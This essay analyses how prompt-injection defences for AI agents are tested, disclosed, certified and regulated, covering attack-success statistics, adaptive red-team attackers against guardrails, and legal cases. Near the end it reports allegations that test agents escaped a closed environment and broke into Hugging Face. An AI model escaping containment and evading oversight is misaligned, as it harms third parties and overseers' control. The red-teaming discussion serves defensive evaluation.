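The Decoder ran a headline saying Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in browsers, because no attack had worked in 129 test scenarios. How much does a result like this prove?

Suppose each trial has the same independent chance *p* of a successful attack. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is called the 95% upper bound, and it solves

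(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so when no attack succeeds in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate *p* is close to 3 ÷ *n* for small *p*. This is the rule of three. With no successes in 300 trials, the upper bound is about 1%. A defence that fails 1% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of stopping every attack in a 300-trial test.

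| Trials with no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A test of 129 scenarios with no successful attacks can't rule out an attack success rate of 2%, and a vendor who wants to claim 99.99% protection needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If a vendor runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and each scenario gives the same result every time, the 300 trials count as only 30. The upper bound is then about 10%.

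The hardest condition to meet is that the attacks in the test must come from the same source as the attacks the defence will face. A pollster can estimate a country's vote from 1,000 people chosen at random, but not if somebody can change who votes after seeing the poll. An adaptive attacker creates a similar problem by designing new attacks to beat the defence. Nasr and colleagues did this, and testing with old attacks could not have predicted how well the new ones worked, however many trials were run.

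In the Fable 5.1 card's browser tests, testers developed attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then tried them on newer ones. If the 129 scenarios worked the same way, the zero means that attacks made for an old model failed against a new one. That is useful to know, but it is far from solving the problem.

### What the system cards disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes its main prompt injection figures from tests with GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, which come from outside text, up from 96.23%. It withstood 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

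The table compares what accompanies those figures with what accompanies the Gray Swan figures for Fable 5.1:

| Item | Fable 5.1 (Gray Swan tests) | GPT-6 Astra (GPT-Red tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Contestants' old attacks, and Shade | The developer's own GPT-Red |
| Knowledge | Shade had practised on the same 40 tasks | Not given |
| Effort | 200 attempts per task, but no price | Not given |
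| Static or adaptive | Both, though nobody retrained Shade on the new model | Automated, with no account of how far it adapted to Astra |
| Repeated tries | 1, 10 and 15 tries, and any success in 200 | Average per query only |
| Worst case | Rates by kind of work, and number of tasks broken | Separate averages for direct and indirect attacks |
| With and without guardrails | Both | Not given |
| False positives | Not given | Not given |
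| Version | Final version, with the share answered by an older model | Dated, with a log of later corrections |

The Astra column covers only OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI also had Gray Swan test the model.

Even if a defence succeeds on 99.79% of queries, an attacker with 100 queries would have about a 19% chance of at least one success if each query were an independent attempt. The case of Opus 4.5 is a reason not to trust that calculation, but OpenAI gives no measured figure for GPT-Red's repeated injection attempts to replace it. OpenAI does publish one for jailbreaks, where it counts the model as successful only if it withstands all *n* attempts, and shows how the result changes as *n* grows.

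OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so part of the improvement may come from Astra learning to resist one particular attacker. OpenAI addressed this in its static jailbreak tests by using an attacker it had kept out of training to write half the prompts. Readers would want to know whether it did the same for prompt injection.

Google has disclosed the least of the three, at least for Gemini 3. VentureBeat found that Google published only relative improvements for that model, with no rates for repeated attempts and no comparison with safeguards on and off. Google did name four outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute. A relative improvement is hard to use because "half as many attacks succeed" could mean a fall from 60% to 30% or from 0.6% to 0.3%.

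Buyers can find an absolute figure for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash in Anthropic's card. Attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time after 15 tries, the lowest rate for any model not made by Anthropic. Gray Swan ran the test, but Anthropic is a competitor, and it acknowledges that the rival models may or may not have had extra safeguards.

Both September cards describe models that their developers have since replaced. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and a week earlier Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's card for Claude 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A company that bought one of the September models because of its figures would already need to check the figures again before upgrading.

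### Claims that no event could refute

In *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Cormac Herley pointed out that a break-in proves a system was insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure, because the next attack might work.

Herley concluded that no event can disprove the claim that a company must have a particular guardrail to be secure. If a company without the guardrail suffers a break-in, the claim looks right. If nothing happens, the person making the claim can answer that the company has been lucky so far. Advice of this kind therefore piles up, since a new attack can justify adding a measure, but no period without attacks is long enough to justify dropping one.

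The opposite claim, that a guardrail is enough, is easier to refute because it takes only one successful attack. Vendors can avoid being refuted by making vague claims. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". One successful injection wouldn't contradict that, and it's unclear how many would. Williams (2026), in *Unpacking Prompt Injection*, advises caution about products described as "prompt-injection resistant" and considers such claims narrow at best. But a narrow claim is a good one if the vendor states its limits.

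Several narrower claims can be tested. Anyone with the same collection of attacks can check whether a guardrail stops 99% of them. A vendor who says that a skilled outsider with $10,000 and a week won't find a working attack can hire several skilled outsiders and give each of them that budget and time. If they fail, the claim has survived a serious test, though somebody cleverer may still succeed. Testing whether the guardrail reduces customers' losses requires a randomised trial, as it would for antivirus software.

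A company can also run a drill to measure how many minutes it takes to notice that a model has been manipulated and to step in. Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ told Williams that acceptable risk depends on knowing both of these times, as well as what the manipulated model could affect.

### How companies sell guardrails

The bluntest criticism of the guardrail business is Sander Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, an early prompt injection competition, and was one of Nasr's co-authors.

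In the typical sale Schulhoff describes, a security chief worried about prompt injection calls a vendor, whose automated attack tool soon gets the company's model to produce hate speech or give customers bad advice. The vendor offers a guardrail that supposedly catches almost everything, and the security chief signs a large contract. Schulhoff calls this account "somewhat speculative" and gives no figures for how many sales go this way.

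The technical criticism is better supported. Automated attackers can break every current model, so customers learn little about their own system from a successful demonstration. Vendors also usually rely on static tests, which use prompts that people wrote to attack other models. Schulhoff suggests that a vendor's automated attacker would break the vendor's own guardrail too. A customer could reasonably ask to see that test before buying.

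Some of the other arguments are weaker. Schulhoff points out that nobody could try every possible prompt for a model like GPT-5, because the number of them has a million zeros. But a random sample of 300 gives the same upper bound whether there are a million possible prompts or vastly more. The real difficulty is that attackers don't choose prompts at random. Schulhoff also says guardrails don't discourage attackers, because contestants in live challenges kept going until they got through. But people who enter a contest to break guardrails are a poor guide to criminals, who can switch to an easier target.

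Schulhoff concludes that guardrails "likely make you overconfident", but he doesn't measure anyone's confidence. He also sells courses and private attack testing, so he stands to gain if people distrust guardrails. In February 2026 he added a correction admitting that his post had misdescribed CaMeL, the system that locks an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text.

An adaptive test in a laboratory can understate the protection a customer gets. Anthropic calls the Shade test "deliberately permissive", because real attackers seldom know the exact set-up they are attacking, and each extra attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. OpenAI points out that its jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that protect the model in production. These differences are a good reason to publish the test conditions and to give the static result next to the adaptive one, but they don't justify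 publishing only the static result.

### Would a detailed report help attackers?

A report that names a defence's weakest scenario shows attackers where to start. The Fable 5.1 card, for example, reports that the competition attacks worked best when the model was operating a screen.

Determined attackers can find out how strong a defence is by trying to break it, and keeping MELON's design secret did little to protect it. Few buyers can afford to hire Gray Swan to test a defence. Withholding the figures would therefore harm buyers more than it would hinder determined attackers, though it might slow down some less determined ones.

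Publishing the text of a working attack is much more dangerous than publishing its success rate, because other people can copy the text. A vendor can publish the rate and withhold the text, as FAR.AI did with some of the jailbreaks behind its leaderboard. If a test reveals a specific hole that the vendor can close, such as an unchecked button in a browser extension, it makes sense to close the hole before describing it. That doesn't justify withholding the overall success rate until prompt injection is fixed, because nobody knows when that will be.

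### Rewriting a claim

Cherny's "very hard to prompt inject successfully" was a remark about the tests available in July. With the figures that Anthropic published in September, an accurate version for coding would be:

Gray Swan's program Shade made 200 attempts to hijack Opus 5 on each of 40 coding tasks. It had trained on the same tasks against earlier Claude models, but not against Opus 5. With thinking on and our injection probes running, 0.39% of attempts succeeded, and Shade got through at least once on 11 tasks. Without the probes, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, and Shade got through on 27 tasks. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered more than half of the requests. These figures don't show how often the probes interrupt harmless work, or how well an attacker trained against Opus 5 would do.

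Two buyers could sensibly reach different decisions from these results. A company that locks out anyone after a few failed attempts can give a lot of weight to the 0.39%. A company whose agent reads public web pages all day should pay more attention to the 11 tasks, because an attacker can plant one text after another on those pages without anyone noticing.

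## What should regulators require and certificates promise?

Few companies that buy a guardrail will study a system card closely enough to see how the developer tested it. Most would rather have someone they trust check the product and certify it. Regulators like certificates too, because an inspector can quickly see whether a company has one. But a certificate can itself create false confidence if people don't know what the certifier checked.

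### What a certifier can vouch for

Suppose the accountancy firm wants a certificate for the AI assistant that answers its clients' e-mails. A certifier could confirm that the firm has installed a guardrail, that the guardrail passed a test on a particular date, or that the remaining risk is acceptable for this use. The firm might put the same "certified secure" badge on its website in all three cases.

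A certifier can easily check that a guardrail is installed, and nobody is likely to dispute the result. But the guardrail may be weak, or nobody may read its alerts, as Ristic feared would happen with web application firewalls.

A test result gives clients more information, but it goes out of date when the product or the attackers change. A vendor may also be able to keep retaking the test. Suppose a guardrail passes if it stops all of 300 attacks. A guardrail that misses 1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of passing. If the vendor can try ten times, with fresh attacks each time, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 40%. A certifier can deal with this by publishing the failures as well as the passes.

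Clients would most like to know that the remaining risk is acceptable, but that depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. A certifier might rightly approve an assistant that opens one client's folder at a time. If the firm later lets it pay invoices, the approval no longer applies, though the firm may still display it on its website. The firm and its clients may also disagree about what risk is acceptable, because a leak would expose the client's tax return, not the firm's. A certificate of acceptable risk should therefore list the permitted uses and lapse when the firm changes them.

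Antivirus laboratories mostly certify test results, and they repeat their tests to keep up with new malware. AV-TEST, a German laboratory, publishes new results for home users' products every two months, so a scanner that falls behind can lose its certificate fairly quickly.

Frequent tests don't help if the laboratory tests a different version from the one customers use. In 2015 the laboratories AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives and Virus Bulletin withdrew the certificates they had given that year to the Chinese company Qihoo 360. The versions Qihoo had submitted used Bitdefender's detection engine, which was off by default in the versions most Qihoo customers had. A guardrail vendor could similarly submit a very strict version for testing and sell a looser one that interrupts less work. The certifier can guard against this by buying the product as an ordinary customer would.

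### A seal that bad websites wanted

In the 2000s many websites displayed privacy seals from TRUSTe, which charged them up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one. It used data on about half a million popular websites from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's programs signed up at each site with a fresh e-mail address and installed any software it offered, so that the company could count the junk mail and look for spyware.

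| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Here, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

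Adverse selection probably explains why sites with a seal did worse: the people with most to hide are keenest to get the certificate. The seal itself probably didn't make any site worse. Microsoft needed a seal less than Maxmoolah.com did. Maxmoolah.com promised free gifts, and visitors who entered an address could expect 485 e-mails a week. Sites with sign-up forms or downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, but when Edelman looked only at those sites, the ones with a seal still did worse.

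TRUSTe did little to keep bad applicants out. It relied largely on sites' descriptions of their own practices, and its rules didn't restrict spyware or the amount of e-mail a site could send. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. By its own account, none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion and called its own process rigorous, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and the rest had to make changes first. Both claims are consistent with the table, because a site can improve its privacy policy and still send 485 e-mails a week. TRUSTe could fairly object that SiteAdvisor measured things the seal didn't cover. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, thought that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. If they did, the seal misled them even when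 TRUSTe applied its own rules correctly.

BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureaus, examined applicants in more detail and had a better record. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the study, about 1%, were untrustworthy. We would expect seven at the rate for other sites, so the difference could be luck. BBBOnLine was also slow, having issued only 631 privacy seals in total, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. A certifier that websites pay can lose business by being strict, and TRUSTe earned nothing from sites it turned away.

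The seals may have misled regulators too. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. Edelman suggested that the agency might reconsider.

### A certificate that seems to work

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, has much better figures. An organisation gets a certificate for having five kinds of basic protection, such as firewalls. Infosecurity Magazine describes the lower of the scheme's two levels as a verified self-assessment. According to the NCSC, organisations with a certificate are 92% less likely to claim on cyber insurance than those without one. The figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with certification.

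Feryal Clark, then the UK's minister for cybersecurity, quoted the 92% figure in her speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* and concluded that the scheme "is working". But The Record pointed out that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations had a certificate. Those that volunteer are probably more careful than the rest, and many might have avoided trouble anyway. Some may also have never claimed because they forgot about their free insurance.

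If certified firms make 92% fewer claims, they make 8% as many. Suppose they were already careful enough that, without the scheme, they would have made 25% as many. Certification would then have cut their claims by 68%, from 25% of the usual rate to 8%. Selection could explain the whole difference only if these firms were more than twelve times safer to begin with, which is possible but seems unlikely.

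CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) cites an earlier NCSC finding that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. This comparison is slightly better because sharing a policy makes the two groups more alike, though the certified organisations still chose to apply for certification.

The wealth management firm St James's Place removed that choice by requiring the higher level of certification across its network of partner businesses. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* reports about 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. Careless partners had to comply too, so this is better evidence that the controls themselves have an effect. But the figure only compares incidents before and after the requirement, without a control group. A company may impose such a rule after an unusually bad year, in which case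 incidents would probably have fallen anyway.

Self-assessment can't explain why Cyber Essentials and TRUSTe had different results, because both relied partly on it. I suspect it matters more who benefits from meeting the standard.

A firm with a Cyber Essentials certificate has installed protections for its own computers, and it suffers if they fail. A spammer with a privacy seal has no such reason to behave well, because the harm falls on its visitors. A guardrail certificate could resemble either case. The accountancy firm loses money if its assistant leaks files, but the vendor that displays the badge may lose nothing.

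The scheme also has a modest aim. In the evaluation that CyberSmart summarises, 80% of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. That belief fits the insurance data. A law firm would have false confidence if it expected the same certificate to protect its merger files from a determined professional attacker.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include software that screens job applications. It should therefore eventually apply to the recruiter whose model follows a hidden instruction in a CV. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. They must also resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where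 appropriate, developers must take measures against inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes.

The Act sensibly requires "appropriate" protection rather than perfect protection, which nobody can provide, but the word leaves a lot open. Article 15 requires developers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 extends this to the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they have tested. Neither article sets a maximum attack success rate, or specifies how skilled the attacker should be or how many tries to allow. A developer could plausibly comply by quoting a good result from a static test.

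*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies several legal difficulties with these provisions. It is also unclear how far they cover jailbreaks, because the duty concerns "unauthorised third parties" and the person who jailbreaks a chatbot is often its authorised user.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. If a developer follows a harmonised standard, one formally recognised by the EU, authorities presume that its system complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard. It concerned how an organisation manages quality, so a company could follow it faithfully and still sell a weak guardrail.

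The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.

### A known vulnerability that nobody can patch

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has a rule that sounds much stricter. It says manufacturers must sell products with digital elements, such as software and connected devices, "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Prompt injection is well known in the field, and attackers exploit it. Read literally, the rule might keep off the market any product that lets a language model act on strangers' text.

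However, the rule applies only "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment. Sorena AI's *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch*, a guide to the law, explains that products needn't be free of all vulnerabilities. Its companion guide, *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Vulnerability Handling* (2026), describes duties beyond patching, such as documenting vulnerabilities and assessing their risks.

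Under the Act, a vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could effectively use it in practical conditions. One sensible reading separates the weakness from what an attacker can do with it. Suppose two e-mail assistants use the same model and the same guardrail. One can search every file and write to any address, so an attacker has a known way to steal data. The other can open only the sender's own folder and reply only to the address on record. An injection may work on both, but an attacker would gain nothing useful from the second. On this reading, the manufacturer could sell the second assistant but not the first.

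That would be a good result, because it would reward limits that work even when the guardrail fails. But regulators might let a manufacturer add a guardrail, write in its risk assessment that the risk is now low, and sell the first assistant anyway. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE has already proposed, in *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), that good vulnerability handling should count as mitigation when a manufacturer can't remotely fix a known flaw before a product goes on sale. That makes sense for a boxed router that will get an update when its owner plugs it in, but an AI assistant's owner could wait years for a fix, because no update removes prompt injection.

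Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours, as TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* explains. These reports could eventually give regulators a count of real prompt injection attacks, which they now lack. Regulators will first have to decide whether a reworded injection counts as a new vulnerability.

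Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1*, a high-risk AI product that meets that Act's requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. If regulators accept a guardrail as enough under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer may be able to rely on it under the AI Act too.

### Voluntary standards and insurance

Companies that want guidance sooner can use voluntary documents. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025 as TS 104 223, building on a British code of practice. It has since turned them into a full European standard, EN 304 223. The requirements are mostly practices, such as assessing threats, testing before release and monitoring the system in use. An auditor can check that a company has followed these practices, but the standard sets no pass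 mark for resisting attacks. NIST's guidance on adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, classifies known attacks and describes the limits of defences against them. It is more useful for deciding what to test than for certifying that a product is safe.

Insurers have started to combine certificates with cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, offers insurance alongside AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. This could avoid the bad incentives TRUSTe had, because an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage.

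Insurers have trouble with losses that happen all at once, though. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $20,000 to a prompt injection. It should expect to pay an average of $200,000 a year. If the attacks are independent, it will usually pay about ten claims a year. If all the firms use the same guardrail and one text gets past every copy, it may pay nothing for decades and then owe $20 million in a week. A sensible insurer would limit how many customers share a guardrail, or charge those customers more. It would also exclude some losses, so a firm that relies on being insured should check whether its policy covers prompt injection.

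### A weapons scanner that missed a knife

Regulators can also punish misleading claims without setting any technical standard. In November 2024 the FTC brought a case against Evolv, whose AI-powered scanners look for weapons at the entrances of more than 800 American schools. The agency alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless objects. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then stabbed a student with it. When officials made the scanners more sensitive, the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

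These were allegations, and the case ended in a settlement without a court finding. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law. The proposed settlement would require Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts, and would bar it from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, false alarms, labour costs and test results.

The settlement let Evolv keep selling an imperfect scanner, and some customers still wanted one. In *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, a Utah school district told KSL that the scanners were an "effective deterrent" and that fewer weapons had come onto campus since it installed them. The district's figures can't show whether the scanners caused the drop. But a scanner that misses some knives may well deter pupils from bringing them, and a school can benefit from that without believing the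 scanner catches everything.

In her *Concurring and Dissenting Statement*, FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak (2024) supported the settlement partly because it protected children as well as the schools that bought the scanners. With AI guardrails too, the people at risk often have no say in the purchase and never see the advertising.

### The cases about AI safeguards

An FTC spokesperson confirmed in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios had reported the subpoenas first, citing a person familiar with the investigation. According to that person, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials as well as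 documents about incidents and safeguards. The FTC could use these to compare what the companies advertised with what they knew. A subpoena is only a demand for evidence, and the FTC hasn't announced any findings against either company.

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The case concerns a July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight during such tests, but missed or ignored signs that agents had already got out and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

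California argues that OpenAI's conduct was unfair competition and a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. OpenAI has confirmed that the attack happened, but the court has yet to decide whether the company misled anyone or broke the law.

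If California's account is right, the public had false confidence in a barrier that agents had already crossed. The nuisance claim could matter even more for other companies, such as Hugging Face, which hadn't bought protection from OpenAI and so would have gained little from a rule about honest advertising. A successful nuisance claim would let a state act on behalf of people put at risk by a weak safeguard, whatever its developer had said about it.

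### Five ways to regulate a partial defence

A regulator could require particular controls, as Cyber Essentials does. Inspectors can check these easily, and judging by the insurance figures, a short list of basic protections seems to prevent much ordinary harm. But security requirements tend to accumulate, as Herley argued, so a guardrail may stay on the list long after attackers have learned to beat it. Controls such as payment limits and tamper-proof logs are safer to require, because rewording an attack doesn't make them obsolete.

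Regulators could instead require a result, such as no more than 1% of attacks succeeding, and let companies find the cheapest way to achieve it. This rewards better defences instead of longer checklists. But the result depends on the attacker. A rule based on static tests would have approved many of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Adaptive tests would be better, but they cost more, and two competent teams may get different results.

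Disclosure is cheap and leaves the decision to buyers, which is attractive because a shop and a law firm need different things from the same guardrail. However, people may not read what companies disclose. TRUSTe told visitors in its terms not to rely on its certificates, yet businesses kept paying for the seal, presumably because visitors did rely on it. Edelman suggested that regulators could publish complaints about certified sites, as the US government does for airlines. Publishing complaints about guardrails would at least give buyers information that the vendor doesn't control.

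Liability gives the vendor a reason to care whether its claims are true, without requiring the regulator to know which defence is best. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable too when they are negligent. But a court may struggle to decide whether the model's developer, the guardrail's vendor or the company that granted the permissions was at fault. The vendor may also be unable to pay. If 1,000 accountancy firms each lost $2 million because one text got past the same guardrail, the losses would total $2 billion, far more than a small vendor could pay. Compensation also comes after the harm, so it does little for someone whose address has leaked to a violent former partner.

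Limits on use apply before an attack happens. A regulator could forbid an agent that reads strangers' messages from paying a new supplier unless a person approves the payment through a separate system. This protects clients who never see a test report, and it doesn't depend on estimates of how often attacks succeed. But too broad a ban would deprive people of useful products, and too narrow a rule would be easy to get around. The rule should also exempt any product with a structural fix for prompt injection, since that product would no longer have the weakness the limits were designed for.

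The choice between these depends mostly on how large the worst loss could be and who would bear it. If a shop's assistant can give away only $20 vouchers, the shop bears the loss and can learn from it, so honest disclosure and liability for false claims are probably enough. If an assistant has access to a refuge's files, neither would repair the damage from a successful attack, and a limit on use is worth its drawbacks even if the guardrail has an excellent certificate.
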